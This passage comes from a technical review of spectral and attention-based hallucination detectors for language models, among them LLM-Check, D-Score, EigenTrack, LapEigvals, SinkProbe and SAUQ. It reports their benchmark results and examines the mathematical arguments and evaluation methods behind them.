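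| Model that wrote the summaries | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.597 | 0.601 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4 | 0.619 | 0.635 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.537 | 0.554 |
| Weighted average, without Llama-2-7B | 0.572 | 0.583 |

The scores work better when Llama-2-7B reads summaries from GPT-4 and the larger Llama models than when it reads its own. This suggests that they mostly reflect how the reading model processes the text, because scores that depended on the writing model's uncertainty should work best when Llama-2-7B reads its own summaries. However, the summaries also differ in length and in the kinds of error they contain. The high figures for GPT-4 are also uncertain. The published percentages imply only 27 hallucinated and 27 faithful summaries, which gives a standard error of about 0.08.

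All these results are weak. Perplexity averages 0.533 and windowed entropy 0.546 on the four other models' summaries, so the internal scores add a few points at most. The news article in the prompt may partly explain the weak results, because most of the tokens LLM-Check averages over come from it.

Some later work also uses a substitute model but needs several answers instead of one. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) has an open model read answers sampled from a closed model, then measures how much the token embeddings differ between each pair of answers.

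### Errors inserted into finished text

The Attention Score was no longer the best-performing method when Sriramanan and colleagues tested it on synthetic errors. They used 250 pairs of passages from FAVA's training data. Both passages in a pair answer the same prompt, which includes reference texts, but a GPT model later inserted errors into one of them. The Big Al article comes from one of these pairs.

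With Llama-2-7B, windowed entropy had an AUROC of 0.770 and perplexity 0.742, compared with 0.696 for the Attention Score and 0.514 for the Hidden Score. With Llama-3-8B, entropy averaged over the whole answer did best, at 0.792, and the Attention Score reached 0.719.

An inserted error replaces words that fit the surrounding text with words that may not, so it probably affects the next-token probabilities directly. A model that writes a falsehood itself tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability. The results on inserted errors may therefore be weak evidence about natural hallucinations.

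The Hidden Score's poor result also shows how the prompt can interfere, because AUROC compares passages across different prompts as well as within each pair. Even if the false passage scored slightly higher in all 250 pairs, large differences between prompts could still bring the AUROC close to 0.5.

### Runtime and newer models

The strongest argument for LLM-Check is its speed. On one Nvidia A5000 graphics card, computing the Attention Score at all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B took 0.22 seconds per passage, and the Hidden Score took 2.72 seconds. The Hidden Score is slower because it needs a singular value decomposition at every layer. EigenScore took 97.6 seconds, including the time to generate the additional passages, or about 450 times as long as the Attention Score. The difference would be smaller for short answers, which take less time to sample.

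The Attention Score's accuracy varies widely between newer models. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) tested it on five datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.769 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.743 for Qwen3-8B and 0.740 for Gemma-4-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.501, about what guessing would give, while the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.723. Binkowski and colleagues also got a near-chance result with the score on Llama-3.1-8B.

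### Counting the large directions

*D-Score*, published in July 2026, replaces the Hidden Score's average with a count. It uses the same matrix H, again without centering, and sorts the singular values from largest to smallest. For a chosen tolerance τ greater than 1,

D-Score = the number of singular values σᵢ for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

If the singular values are 100, 40, 12, 6 and 2 and the tolerance is 10, only the first three are at least a tenth of the largest, so the score is 3. A higher count signals a hallucination. (The paper's introduction prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the formal definition and the proofs use the version above.)

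This avoids two of the Hidden Score's weaknesses. Doubling every hidden state leaves the ratios unchanged, and a singular value already too small to count can shrink further without affecting the result. The proposed explanation is that a false claim adds new directions to the hidden states, because the model represents both the claim and some evidence against it. *D-Score* proves that the count rises by at least q if the conflicting evidence adds q sufficiently large directions at right angles to the existing ones. The proof is correct, but whether hallucinations add such directions is an empirical question.

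On FAVA-Annotation, the D-Score's AUROC was 0.629 with Llama-2-7B, 0.639 with Vicuna-7B and 0.670 with Llama-3-8B. On RAGTruth summaries, it was 0.573, 0.602 and 0.615. The D-Score beat the Hidden Score in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. But the tables leave out the Attention Score, which did better than the D-Score on FAVA-Annotation with all three models. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, the Attention Score did worse, at 0.542.

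The results again come from the best layer for each model. Passage length may also be a simpler explanation for the gain over the Hidden Score. The D-Score is a raw count that can grow with the number of tokens, whereas the Hidden Score is an average. Longer passages have more opportunities to contain an error, so a score that rises with length could do well for that reason alone. *D-Score* acknowledges the effect of length but doesn't report results for passages of similar length.

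A further experiment tested whether the score detects only errors that the model can recognize. The researchers asked each model whether each passage contained a hallucination, then removed the hallucinated passages it had failed to flag, which should raise the AUROC if the idea is right. The AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 with Llama-3-8B and from 0.639 to 0.655 with Vicuna-7B, but stayed at about 0.63 with Llama-2-7B. These results give the idea some support, mostly from Llama-3-8B.

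### Comparing the eigenvalues with noise

Another approach compares the eigenvalues with those that random noise would produce. Random matrix theory supplies the baseline. If a large data matrix contains only independent noise with variance v, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the nonzero eigenvalues of its covariance matrix will fall between

v(1 − √q)² and v(1 + √q)²

where q is the number of coordinates divided by the number of samples. With a variance of 1 and four samples per coordinate, q is 0.25 and the range is 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 10 would be far outside it, which indicates that the data have some structure.

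Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, use this law to follow an answer as the model writes it. At each step, the method joins each token's hidden states from several layers into one long vector and stacks the vectors of the most recent N tokens into a matrix. The squared singular values, divided by N, are the eigenvalues λᵢ. From these it computes 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratio λ₁/λ₂, the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and the spectral entropy

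S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

A small recurrent neural network then takes the sequence of features as input and predicts whether the answer is hallucinated. EigenTrack needs only one pass, but it is a supervised probe rather than a training-free score because this network is trained on labelled answers.

Ettori and colleagues expected and found that hallucinated answers have eigenvalues closer to the noise baseline. These answers had higher entropy, but the sum of their largest eigenvalues was also larger. Both can be true if the total variance is larger, because entropy depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total.

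The best version of EigenTrack had an AUROC of 0.894 on LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.871 for LapEigvals, 0.861 for HaloScope and 0.810 for EigenScore. However, the way the researchers made the hallucinated examples casts doubt on all these figures. They gave the model a passage with either its original question or an unrelated question written by another model. They labelled answers to the original question factual and answers to the unrelated one hallucinated, and used a language model to check the answers. A detector could do well on this test by detecting that the question doesn't match the passage, without learning anything about false answers to ordinary questions.

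The master's thesis *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) presents EigenTrack, a hallucination detector, together with a method for compressing neural networks. EigenTrack's features come from fixed formulas, but the detector itself is trained.

*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) applies the random-matrix approach to attention maps without using labels. It treats each map as a graph and examines the spacing between the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from it. In correct answers, the eigenvalues tend to be spaced apart, as they are in many large random matrices. In hallucinated answers, the spacing is closer to that of points placed independently at random. A score based on this difference had a mean AUROC of 0.71. Correct answers resemble a random matrix here, the reverse of EigenTrack's finding, but the two methods use different matrices and test different properties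 of their eigenvalues.

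## Laplacian eigenvalues of attention graphs

The Attention Score uses only the diagonal of an attention map, so it ignores how each token divides the rest of its attention among earlier tokens. Binkowski and colleagues designed LapEigvals to use more of the map. They treat the map as a graph and compute the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix.

### From an attention map to a Laplacian

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In an attention graph, each token is a node, and each attention weight is the weight of an edge between two tokens. A graph's adjacency matrix is the table of all its edge weights, so an attention map A is the adjacency matrix of its attention graph.

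The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges. The degree matrix D holds the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the Laplacian is the difference

L = D − A

If the edges have no direction, the eigenvalues of L describe how well connected the graph is. For two nodes joined by an edge of weight w, the Laplacian has rows (w, −w) and (−w, w) and eigenvalues 0 and 2w, so the second eigenvalue approaches zero as the edge weakens. In larger graphs, too, a small second eigenvalue means that two parts of the graph are connected only by weak edges, which form a bottleneck. Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because they suspected that hallucinations occur when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information between tokens.

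Attention edges do have a direction, so each token has two possible degrees. The weights in its row always sum to 1, which makes the row sum useless as a feature. LapEigvals therefore uses the column, which holds the attention that the token receives from itself and later tokens. Early tokens can receive attention from more tokens than late ones, so the method takes an average. For token i of m, the degree is

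dᵢ = (aᵢᵢ + … + aₘᵢ) / (m − i + 1)

### LapEigvals

Because A is lower-triangular and D is diagonal, L is also lower-triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, dᵢ − aᵢᵢ.

For each attention head, LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues and keeps the k largest. It then joins the values from every head and layer into one vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so k = 100 gives 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis reduces them to 512, and logistic regression converts a weighted sum of those into an estimated probability that the answer is hallucinated.

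The regression is trained on labelled answers, so LapEigvals is a supervised probe even though its eigenvalues come from a fixed formula. A trained probe does not work on a model with a different number of layers or heads. The prompt and answer together must contain at least k tokens.

Binkowski and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, using six question-answering datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the researchers discarded those it could not judge. They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They tried values of k from 5 to 100 and reported the best result, which may slightly inflate the scores. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.0.

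| Method | CoQA | HaluEval | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score (no labels) | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Classifier on each head's log-determinant | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Classifier on the largest diagonal entries of A | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| LapEigvals | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

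LapEigvals beats the Attention Score by 0.25 to 0.36 AUROC, but most of that gap comes from training on labels. It beats a classifier on log-determinants, also trained on labels, by only 0.02 to 0.06. The first comparison also slightly understates the Attention Score because it combines all the layers. With the best single layer, as in LLM-Check, the Attention Score's AUROC is between 0.53 and 0.64.

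The improvement over the other two classifiers is still useful, and it doesn't depend on a large k. On TriviaQA, LapEigvals with five eigenvalues per head did better than the classifier that uses 100 diagonal entries of A per head. The AUROC of LapEigvals ranged only from 0.882 to 0.895 across four prompts.

Binkowski and colleagues also found that, on CoQA, 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads had Laplacian eigenvalues that differed significantly between hallucinated and correct answers, compared with 40% for the log-determinants. However, they counted each of a head's ten largest eigenvalues as a separate observation. This gave the Laplacian ten times as many data points from the same answers, so its differences would reach significance more often even if it were no more informative.

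### Each eigenvalue is a sink score minus self-attention

Three researchers, two of whom had worked on LapEigvals, later found a simpler description of its eigenvalues. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, start from attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention while adding little meaning. The marker that opens a text is often one. A token's **sink score** is the average attention it receives from itself and the tokens after it. This is exactly the degree dᵢ in LapEigvals, so

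eigenvalue = sink score − self-attention

The three-token map from the previous section, with the rows (1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), gives these values:

| Token | Total attention received | Tokens that can attend to it | Sink score | Self-attention | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.3 | 3 | 0.767 | 1.0 | −0.233 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.3 | −0.050 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0 |

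The published definition of the sink score has an indexing error. It numbers the tokens from 1 to T and sums the attention that token i receives from tokens i through T, which is T − i + 1 terms, but divides by T − i. In the example, the first token would then have an average attention of 1.15, although no weight can exceed 1, and the third token's score would require dividing by zero. The denominator would be correct if the numbering started at 0. LapEigvals divides by the number of nonzero entries in the column, so the identity holds once the sink score's denominator is corrected.

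A token's eigenvalue is positive if later tokens attend to it more, on average, than it attends to itself. The last token has no later tokens, so its eigenvalue is always zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is 1 and its eigenvalue is never positive. LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so it may leave out the first token, even though that token is often the strongest attention sink.

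### What remains of the bottleneck explanation

The identity removes most of the reason to expect these eigenvalues to detect bottlenecks. The Laplacian eigenvalues of an undirected graph depend on how all its edges are arranged, but those in LapEigvals depend only on the diagonal and column averages of the attention matrix.

Suppose that the third token in a text gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the second, while the fourth token gives 0.2 to the first and 0.6 to the second. If the third and fourth tokens swap these weights, the first two tokens still receive the same total attention, and no token's self-attention changes. Every eigenvalue therefore stays the same, even though the third token now draws mostly on the second and the fourth mostly on the first.

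This argument does not affect the AUROCs. They are evidence that the balance between attention sinks and self-attention differs between correct and hallucinated answers, but not that something blocks the flow of information.

Attention sinks also affect the original Attention Score. Each row of the attention map sums to 1, so a token that gives more weight to a sink has less left for itself and other tokens. Strong sinks therefore tend to lower the diagonal entries and the log-determinant. A token can also have low self-attention because it spreads its attention over many others.

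### SinkProbe

If sink scores predict hallucinations, a detector can use them directly. SinkProbe trains a logistic regression on the k largest sink scores from each head, without subtracting self-attention. Like LapEigvals, it is a supervised probe.

Binkowski and colleagues tested it on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, two of which contain mathematics problems. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations. These are the results for the largest model, Mistral-Nemo:

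| Method | GSM8K | HaluEval | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score (no labels) | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.659 | 0.678 | 0.773 |
| Classifier on log-determinants | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.847 |
| LapEigvals | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.765 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| SinkProbe | 0.811 | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.876 |

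SinkProbe leads LapEigvals by 0.01 to 0.03 here. Its lead over the best competing method is usually about 0.01, often less than the variation between the five test splits. The results are good evidence that subtracting self-attention is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that SinkProbe is the best attention-based probe.

The Attention Score does much better in the SinkProbe experiments than in the LapEigvals experiments, with an AUROC of 0.678 instead of 0.532 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The model and dataset are the same, so the difference probably comes from the implementation or the prompts. The SinkProbe version averages over tokens. An earlier version summed over them, which would have made it depend more on length.

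SinkProbe needs few sink scores. Performance rises sharply as k increases from 2 to 5 and then changes little. The highest-scoring sink is almost always in the prompt, while lower-ranked ones are more often in the answer, especially on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. When Binkowski and colleagues trained a version of the probe to keep most weights at zero, it used only 1% to 4% of its inputs. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, it used 38 of 6,720 sink scores.

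A high sink score does not mean that a token has much influence on the model's output. Each token has a **value vector**, which holds the information that it passes to the tokens attending to it. The output of a head for token u is

oᵤ = aᵤ₁v₁ + … + aᵤᵤvᵤ

where vᵢ is the value vector of token i. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, a token can give it most of its attention and receive almost nothing. If the vector is long, the sink can dominate the output.

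Binkowski and colleagues conclude that their probe relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors. Their evidence is indirect. For Llama-3.2-3B, they compared the lengths of attention outputs in hallucinated and correct answers and found the largest differences in the middle layers, where the probe also gave sink scores the most weight. This correlation doesn't hold in every layer, and they did not alter the sinks to see whether the model would hallucinate less.

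### Orientation blindness

In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove a more general limit on what the eigenvalues or singular values of an attention matrix can reveal. They first divide each attention weight by the square root of its column's sum, which reduces the influence of tokens that receive a lot of attention. Transposing the resulting matrix M gives Mᵀ, which reverses the direction of every edge.

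The theorem states that any score that depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, has the same value for M and Mᵀ. This is because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values and the same symmetric part. Dahlem and colleagues call these scores orientation-blind.

Their example has two tokens. M has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the second token attends to the first. Mᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the first token attends to the second. Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0 and the same symmetric part, with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). They differ only in the antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, which changes sign when M is transposed.

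Dahlem and colleagues also prove that transpose-invariant scores, taken together, can distinguish any two matrices except a matrix and its transpose, so direction is the only information they must lose. In most language models, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the direction is known in advance and the transposed map never occurs. The loss matters more for models such as BERT, in which attention can run both ways. Any single spectral score will still lose a great deal of other information, for reasons unrelated to direction.

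Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the orientation-blind methods and describe its Laplacian as symmetrized, but the published formula uses column averages. Transposing the three-token map changes the eigenvalues from −0.233, −0.05 and 0 to 0, 0.2 and 0.133, so LapEigvals is not orientation-blind. The Attention Score is orientation-blind because transposing a matrix leaves its diagonal unchanged.

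The theorem also gives no reason to expect a particular detector to have a low AUROC, because a score can ignore direction and still separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. Dahlem and colleagues did not run LapEigvals, but they did test a measure of asymmetry, the size of the antisymmetric part relative to M. It was close to chance on most combinations of model and dataset, and adding it to a classifier raised the AUROC by only 0.012 on average. This measure is also the same for M and Mᵀ, so the result cannot settle whether knowing the direction would help.

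### Conductance

**Conductance** ignores the direction of attention but still measures how easily information passes between two groups of tokens. This makes it a better test of the bottleneck idea than the eigenvalues in LapEigvals.

Dahlem and colleagues represent each token by two nodes, one for reading and one for being read, and connect the two kinds with edges weighted by attention. If the nodes are divided into two groups, the conductance of that division is the total weight of the edges between the groups, divided by the smaller of the groups' total degrees. The graph's conductance is the lowest value over all divisions, and a low value means the graph has a bottleneck.

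In the three-token map, the second and third tokens attend to the first with weights of 0.7 and 0.6, so separating the first token from the other two cuts a total weight of 1.3. The first token's nodes have a total degree of 1 + 2.3 = 3.3, and the other tokens' nodes have 2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.7. The conductance of this division is the cut weight divided by the smaller total degree, 1.3/2.7 ≈ 0.48.

Two idealized attention patterns show how much conductance can vary. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, splitting the text at any point gives a conductance of at least 0.2, however long the text is. If each token can attend only to itself and the nine tokens before it, splitting a 1,000-token text in the middle gives a conductance of at most 0.02.

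Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large graphs, but the second-largest singular value of M, σ₂, limits how high or low the conductance φ can be:

φ²/2 ≤ 1 − σ₂ ≤ 2φ

In tests that controlled for answer length, scores based on conductance and σ₂ had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval with five recent models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, with older and smaller models, the AUROCs were only 0.53 to 0.61. Dahlem and colleagues used labels to decide whether high or low values indicated a hallucination. The direction reversed between HaluEval and the medical dataset MedHallu, so bottlenecks cannot be a general sign of hallucination.

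A further test suggests that conductance, like sink scores, mostly measures which tokens receive attention. The researchers compared each attention map with randomized maps in which every token received the same total attention as before. After this adjustment, the AUROC for conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, while the AUROC for the second singular value, σ₂, was still 0.72 to 0.80. σ₂ seems to capture something about how tokens are connected that these totals don't measure.

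### SAUQ

LapEigvals and SinkProbe need labels to combine their features. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) introduces Spectral Attention Uncertainty Quantification (SAUQ), a score that works without labels. It needs only one answer and combines an attention spectrum with the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

The ordinary singular values of an attention map are a poor basis for such a score because sinks distort them. If all n tokens attend only to the first, the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA is n, which looks like strong information flow even though every token receives the same thing. Viganò and colleagues correct for this by weighting each token by the average attention it receives. If W is the diagonal matrix of these averages, their **token-difference operator** is

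D = (1/n) W⁻¹AᵀA

Here D is no longer the degree matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to whatever all the tokens have in common, which attention passes on unchanged. The other eigenvalues measure how much of the difference between tokens survives the attention step. The participation ratio summarizes them:

s = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (n(λ₁² + … + λₙ²))

If every token attends only to itself, all the eigenvalues are 1 and the participation ratio s is 1. As attention concentrates on a single sink token, s approaches 1/n. The three-token map has eigenvalues of 1, 0.17 and 0.09, so s is 0.51.

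SAUQ computes s in the middle third of the layers, using one head per layer. It chooses the head whose attention among the generated tokens has the highest participation ratio, without the weighting. It then updates a confidence value c at every token:

cₜ = 0.2pₜ + 0.8sₜcₜ₋₁

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t, and the first confidence value is p₁. Suppose that the previous confidence is 0.8 and the new token has a probability of 0.9. With s = 0.5 the new confidence is 0.50, and with s = 0.2 it is 0.31. For each layer, the method averages the negative logarithm of the confidence values and adds 1. The final uncertainty is the highest result from any layer.

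If s were zero at every token, each confidence value after the first would be 0.2pₜ, and SAUQ would rank answers almost exactly as perplexity does. Perplexity is therefore an important baseline, because SAUQ is only worth using if the attention term improves on perplexity alone.

Viganò and colleagues evaluate the scores by **prediction rejection ratio** (PRR) instead of AUROC. PRR measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers rises as a user rejects the most uncertain ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, random rejection scores 0, and a negative value means the ranking is worse than random. The table gives PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B on four question-answering datasets and two summarization datasets, SAMSum and XSum.

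| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU | CoQA | SAMSum | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.080 | −0.051 | 0.208 | 0.093 | −0.373 | −0.998 |
| SAUQ's update rule with log-determinants | 0.114 | 0.331 | 0.560 | 0.309 | 0.529 | 0.305 |
| Perplexity | 0.109 | 0.286 | 0.516 | 0.274 | 0.507 | 0.405 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.566 | 0.420 | 0.244 | 0.257 | 0.500 | 0.393 |
| SAUQ | 0.291 | 0.377 | 0.559 | 0.306 | 0.592 | 0.421 |

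SAUQ far outperforms the Attention Score on every dataset, but much of the gap comes from the token probabilities. The version with log-determinants uses the same probabilities and update rule, and matches SAUQ on MMLU and CoQA. SAUQ's advantage is clearest on TriviaQA and the two summarization datasets. The Attention Score's result on XSum is so negative that it must rank summaries largely in the wrong order. The tests used LM-Polygraph, whose version of the score treats low self-attention as a sign of uncertainty and grows with the length of the text, so this may be weak evidence about the original formula.

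SAUQ beats perplexity on all six datasets, though the difference on XSum is well within the margin of error. The simpler mean token entropy does much better on TriviaQA. With Qwen2.5-7B, SAUQ again beats the Attention Score on average, by 0.372 to 0.051 on question answering and by 0.358 to 0.119 on summarization. But perplexity and mean token entropy both reach 0.381 on summarization with that model, so the attention term doesn't reliably improve on token probabilities.

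Output length explains part of SAUQ's success. SAUQ takes its update rule from an earlier method, RAUQ, which uses the attention each token gives to the previous one. On summarization with Llama-3.1-8B, SAUQ's average lead over RAUQ falls from 0.093 to 0.046 after controlling for output length. Most of the remaining lead comes from XSum, where it grows with the length of the article.

Viganò and colleagues also tried the leading eigenvalues of the token-difference operator as inputs to a supervised probe, as in the LapEigvals experiments. LapEigvals had the higher AUROC on CoQA (0.852 against 0.824) and TriviaQA (0.892 against 0.873). The token-difference eigenvalues did better on TruthfulQA (0.845 against 0.810), and the two methods tied on GSM8K. The token-difference operator takes more compute because it requires multiplying whole attention maps, whereas LapEigvals needs only their column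 averages and diagonals.

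## Why spread should track uncertainty, and where the argument stops

If a model is unsure of an answer, repeated samples should differ, and their hidden states should lie far apart. Chen and colleagues support this intuition with a mathematical argument for their score, EigenScore, which is a log-determinant over the hidden states of sampled answers. The argument is mathematically correct, but EigenScore doesn't meet its conditions, and the argument doesn't apply at all to scores computed from a single answer.

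### The differential-entropy argument

Ordinary entropy, −Σ p log p, applies to discrete outcomes with probabilities p. A hidden state is a vector of real numbers, so the corresponding quantity is the **differential entropy**, −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx, which replaces the probabilities with a density f and the sum with an integral.

For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, it depends only on the covariance matrix Σ:

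H = ½ log det Σ + (d/2)(1 + log 2π)

In one dimension, Σ is the variance. A standard deviation of 1 gives an entropy of 1.42, and a standard deviation of 2 gives 2.11. The second term is the same for every question, so ranking questions by log-determinant gives the same order as ranking them by entropy. Chen and colleagues conclude that EigenScore represents the differential entropy of the answers.

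That is true only if ten answers are enough to estimate Σ and their hidden states roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. For the entropy to reflect uncertainty at all, the distance between hidden states must also reflect how much the answers differ in meaning.

### Ten samples in thousands of dimensions

For Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Ten hidden states contain only 40,960 numbers. Once centered on their mean, the ten states span at most nine dimensions, so at least 4,087 eigenvalues of the estimated covariance matrix are zero. Its determinant is therefore zero, and the estimated entropy is minus infinity.

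EigenScore avoids this by using the 10-by-10 matrix of inner products, which leaves out nearly all the zero eigenvalues, and by adding 0.001 to the eigenvalues that remain. The result measures how far ten points spread within the few directions they span. That spread is reasonable to measure, but it isn't an estimate of log det Σ.

A better formula would not solve the problem. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, prove that the error of any estimate of the log-determinant can shrink to zero only if the number of dimensions becomes small relative to the number of samples. With more dimensions than samples, the error cannot shrink to zero even if Σ is known to be a single number a repeated along the diagonal. The log-determinant is then d log a, so any error in log a is multiplied by d. With ten samples and 4,096 dimensions, a good estimate of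 the log-determinant would typically be off by about 30.

A detector only has to rank questions, which is easier than finding the exact value. In this simple case, doubling *a* raises the log-determinant by about 2,839, so an error of 30 would hardly matter. But a real covariance matrix has millions of unknown entries, and ten answers give no information about most directions. EigenScore may still rank questions well, but the entropy formula doesn't explain why.

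Li and colleagues give a similar proof for Semantic Volume, their log-determinant over external text embeddings, but its steps require incompatible numbers of answers. With n answers in d dimensions, one step requires n to be at most d, because otherwise the determinant is zero. Another inverts a d-by-d matrix, which requires n to be at least d. A third requires n to be much larger than d, so that the sample matrix is close to its expected value. The proof also treats a term containing the total variance as a constant, although the total variance differs between questions and is part of what the score should measure.

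### Clusters instead of a cloud

The hidden states of answers to a short factual question are unlikely to form a Gaussian cloud. If a model answers Norway five times and Sweden five times, the hidden states form two tight clusters. The Gaussian has the highest differential entropy of all distributions with the same covariance, so for any other shape the Gaussian formula gives only an upper limit on the entropy.

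Suppose two equally likely clusters in one dimension are centered at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their differential entropy is −0.19 (unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative). Moving the centers to −10 and 10 doesn't change the entropy, because the clusters are still equally likely and have the same width, but the value from the Gaussian formula rises from 1.42 to 3.72. A log-determinant therefore gives a higher uncertainty score to two distant answers than to two nearby ones, even when the entropy is the same.

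This is not clearly an advantage, because the distance between hidden states can reflect wording as well as meaning. In the printed examples from LLaMA-7B, rewording an answer also moves its hidden state.

Li and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on their embeddings. They measured each vector's distance from the mean, relative to the covariance, and compared these distances with those expected from a Gaussian. The fit was good (R² above 0.8) for 90.5% of the sets of reworded questions and 71.4% of the sets of TriviaQA answers. This is weak support for the assumption, because the mean and covariance are estimated from the same few vectors. With 20 vectors in 20 dimensions, for instance, every squared distance is almost always exactly 18.05, whatever the shape of the data, so the test can be informative only in fewer dimensions.

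### Ten answers in groups of meaning

Even with perfect embeddings, a log-determinant and semantic entropy can rank questions in opposite orders. The following example is a calculation from the formulas, not an experimental result.

Hoche and colleagues imagine perfect embeddings, in which each nonzero eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is the number of answers that share a particular meaning. The calculation assumes hidden states of length 1 and omits the centering step.

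If the answers split five and five, adding EigenScore's constant of 0.001 gives two eigenvalues of 5.001 and eight of 0.001:

(2 × 1.610 − 8 × 6.908) / 10 = −5.20

If eight answers agree and the other two each say something different, the eigenvalues are 8.001, 1.001, 1.001 and seven of 0.001:

(2.080 + 0.001 + 0.001 − 7 × 6.908) / 10 = −4.63

| Group sizes | EigenScore | Effective rank | Semantic entropy |
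|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | −5.20 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 8, 1, 1 | −4.63 | 2.63 | 0.64 |
| 4, 3, 3 | −4.48 | 2.99 | 1.09 |

The 8/1/1 split is more uncertain than the even split by EigenScore but slightly less uncertain by semantic entropy. The measures differ because each new direction replaces a very negative term in EigenScore, log 0.001 = −6.91, with a term of zero or more. Changing only the group sizes, from 8/1/1 to 4/3/3, adds just 0.15 to EigenScore but 0.45 to semantic entropy.

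Changing the constant wouldn't help much. EigenScore would rank the first two rows in the same order as semantic entropy only if the constant were greater than 1, the squared length of each hidden state. Effective rank has no constant and still ranks the 8/1/1 split higher.

If the largest group is the correct one, a randomly chosen answer is right 80% of the time in the 8/1/1 split and at most half the time in the even split. Semantic entropy orders the two splits better, though only by a small margin. The example also contradicts Li and colleagues' description of semantic entropy as a special case of Semantic Volume. Their smaller constant, 10⁻¹⁰, makes a new direction count for even more, so Semantic Volume would also rank the 8/1/1 split higher.

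In practice, the disagreement seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues ran both methods on Llama-2-13B, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.023 higher than semantic entropy's on the biomedical questions in BioASQ and 0.011 lower on SQuAD. A model that gives many different answers is often wrong, so a score that mostly counts different answers can work well even if it isn't an entropy.

### Tokens are not alternative answers

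EigenScore uses ten answers drawn independently from the model's distribution of answers to one question. The Hidden Score has almost the same formula, but it replaces the ten answers with the tokens of a single text.

The score can't estimate the entropy of a distribution over alternative answers, because it is computed from only one answer. In "Oslo is in Norway", each hidden state belongs to a different position in the same sentence, and the model computes it partly from the earlier ones, so the states aren't independent guesses. Running the same text through the model again gives the same vectors and the same score.

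The spread reflects how varied the text is. A correct sentence that names three countries and their capitals has a larger spread than a false sentence that names one. Repeating a phrase lowers the spread, whether or not the phrase is true. Length also affects the spread, even after averaging, because each token leaves fewer unused directions for the tokens after it.

Sriramanan and colleagues describe EigenScore as detection at the "population level" because it assesses a whole set of sampled responses. They offer LLM-Check as a way to assess one fixed response, so it needs a different justification, which they provide.

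### Reacting to false content

Their rationale is that a model's internals react when it processes false content. Uncertainty plays no direct part in this reasoning.

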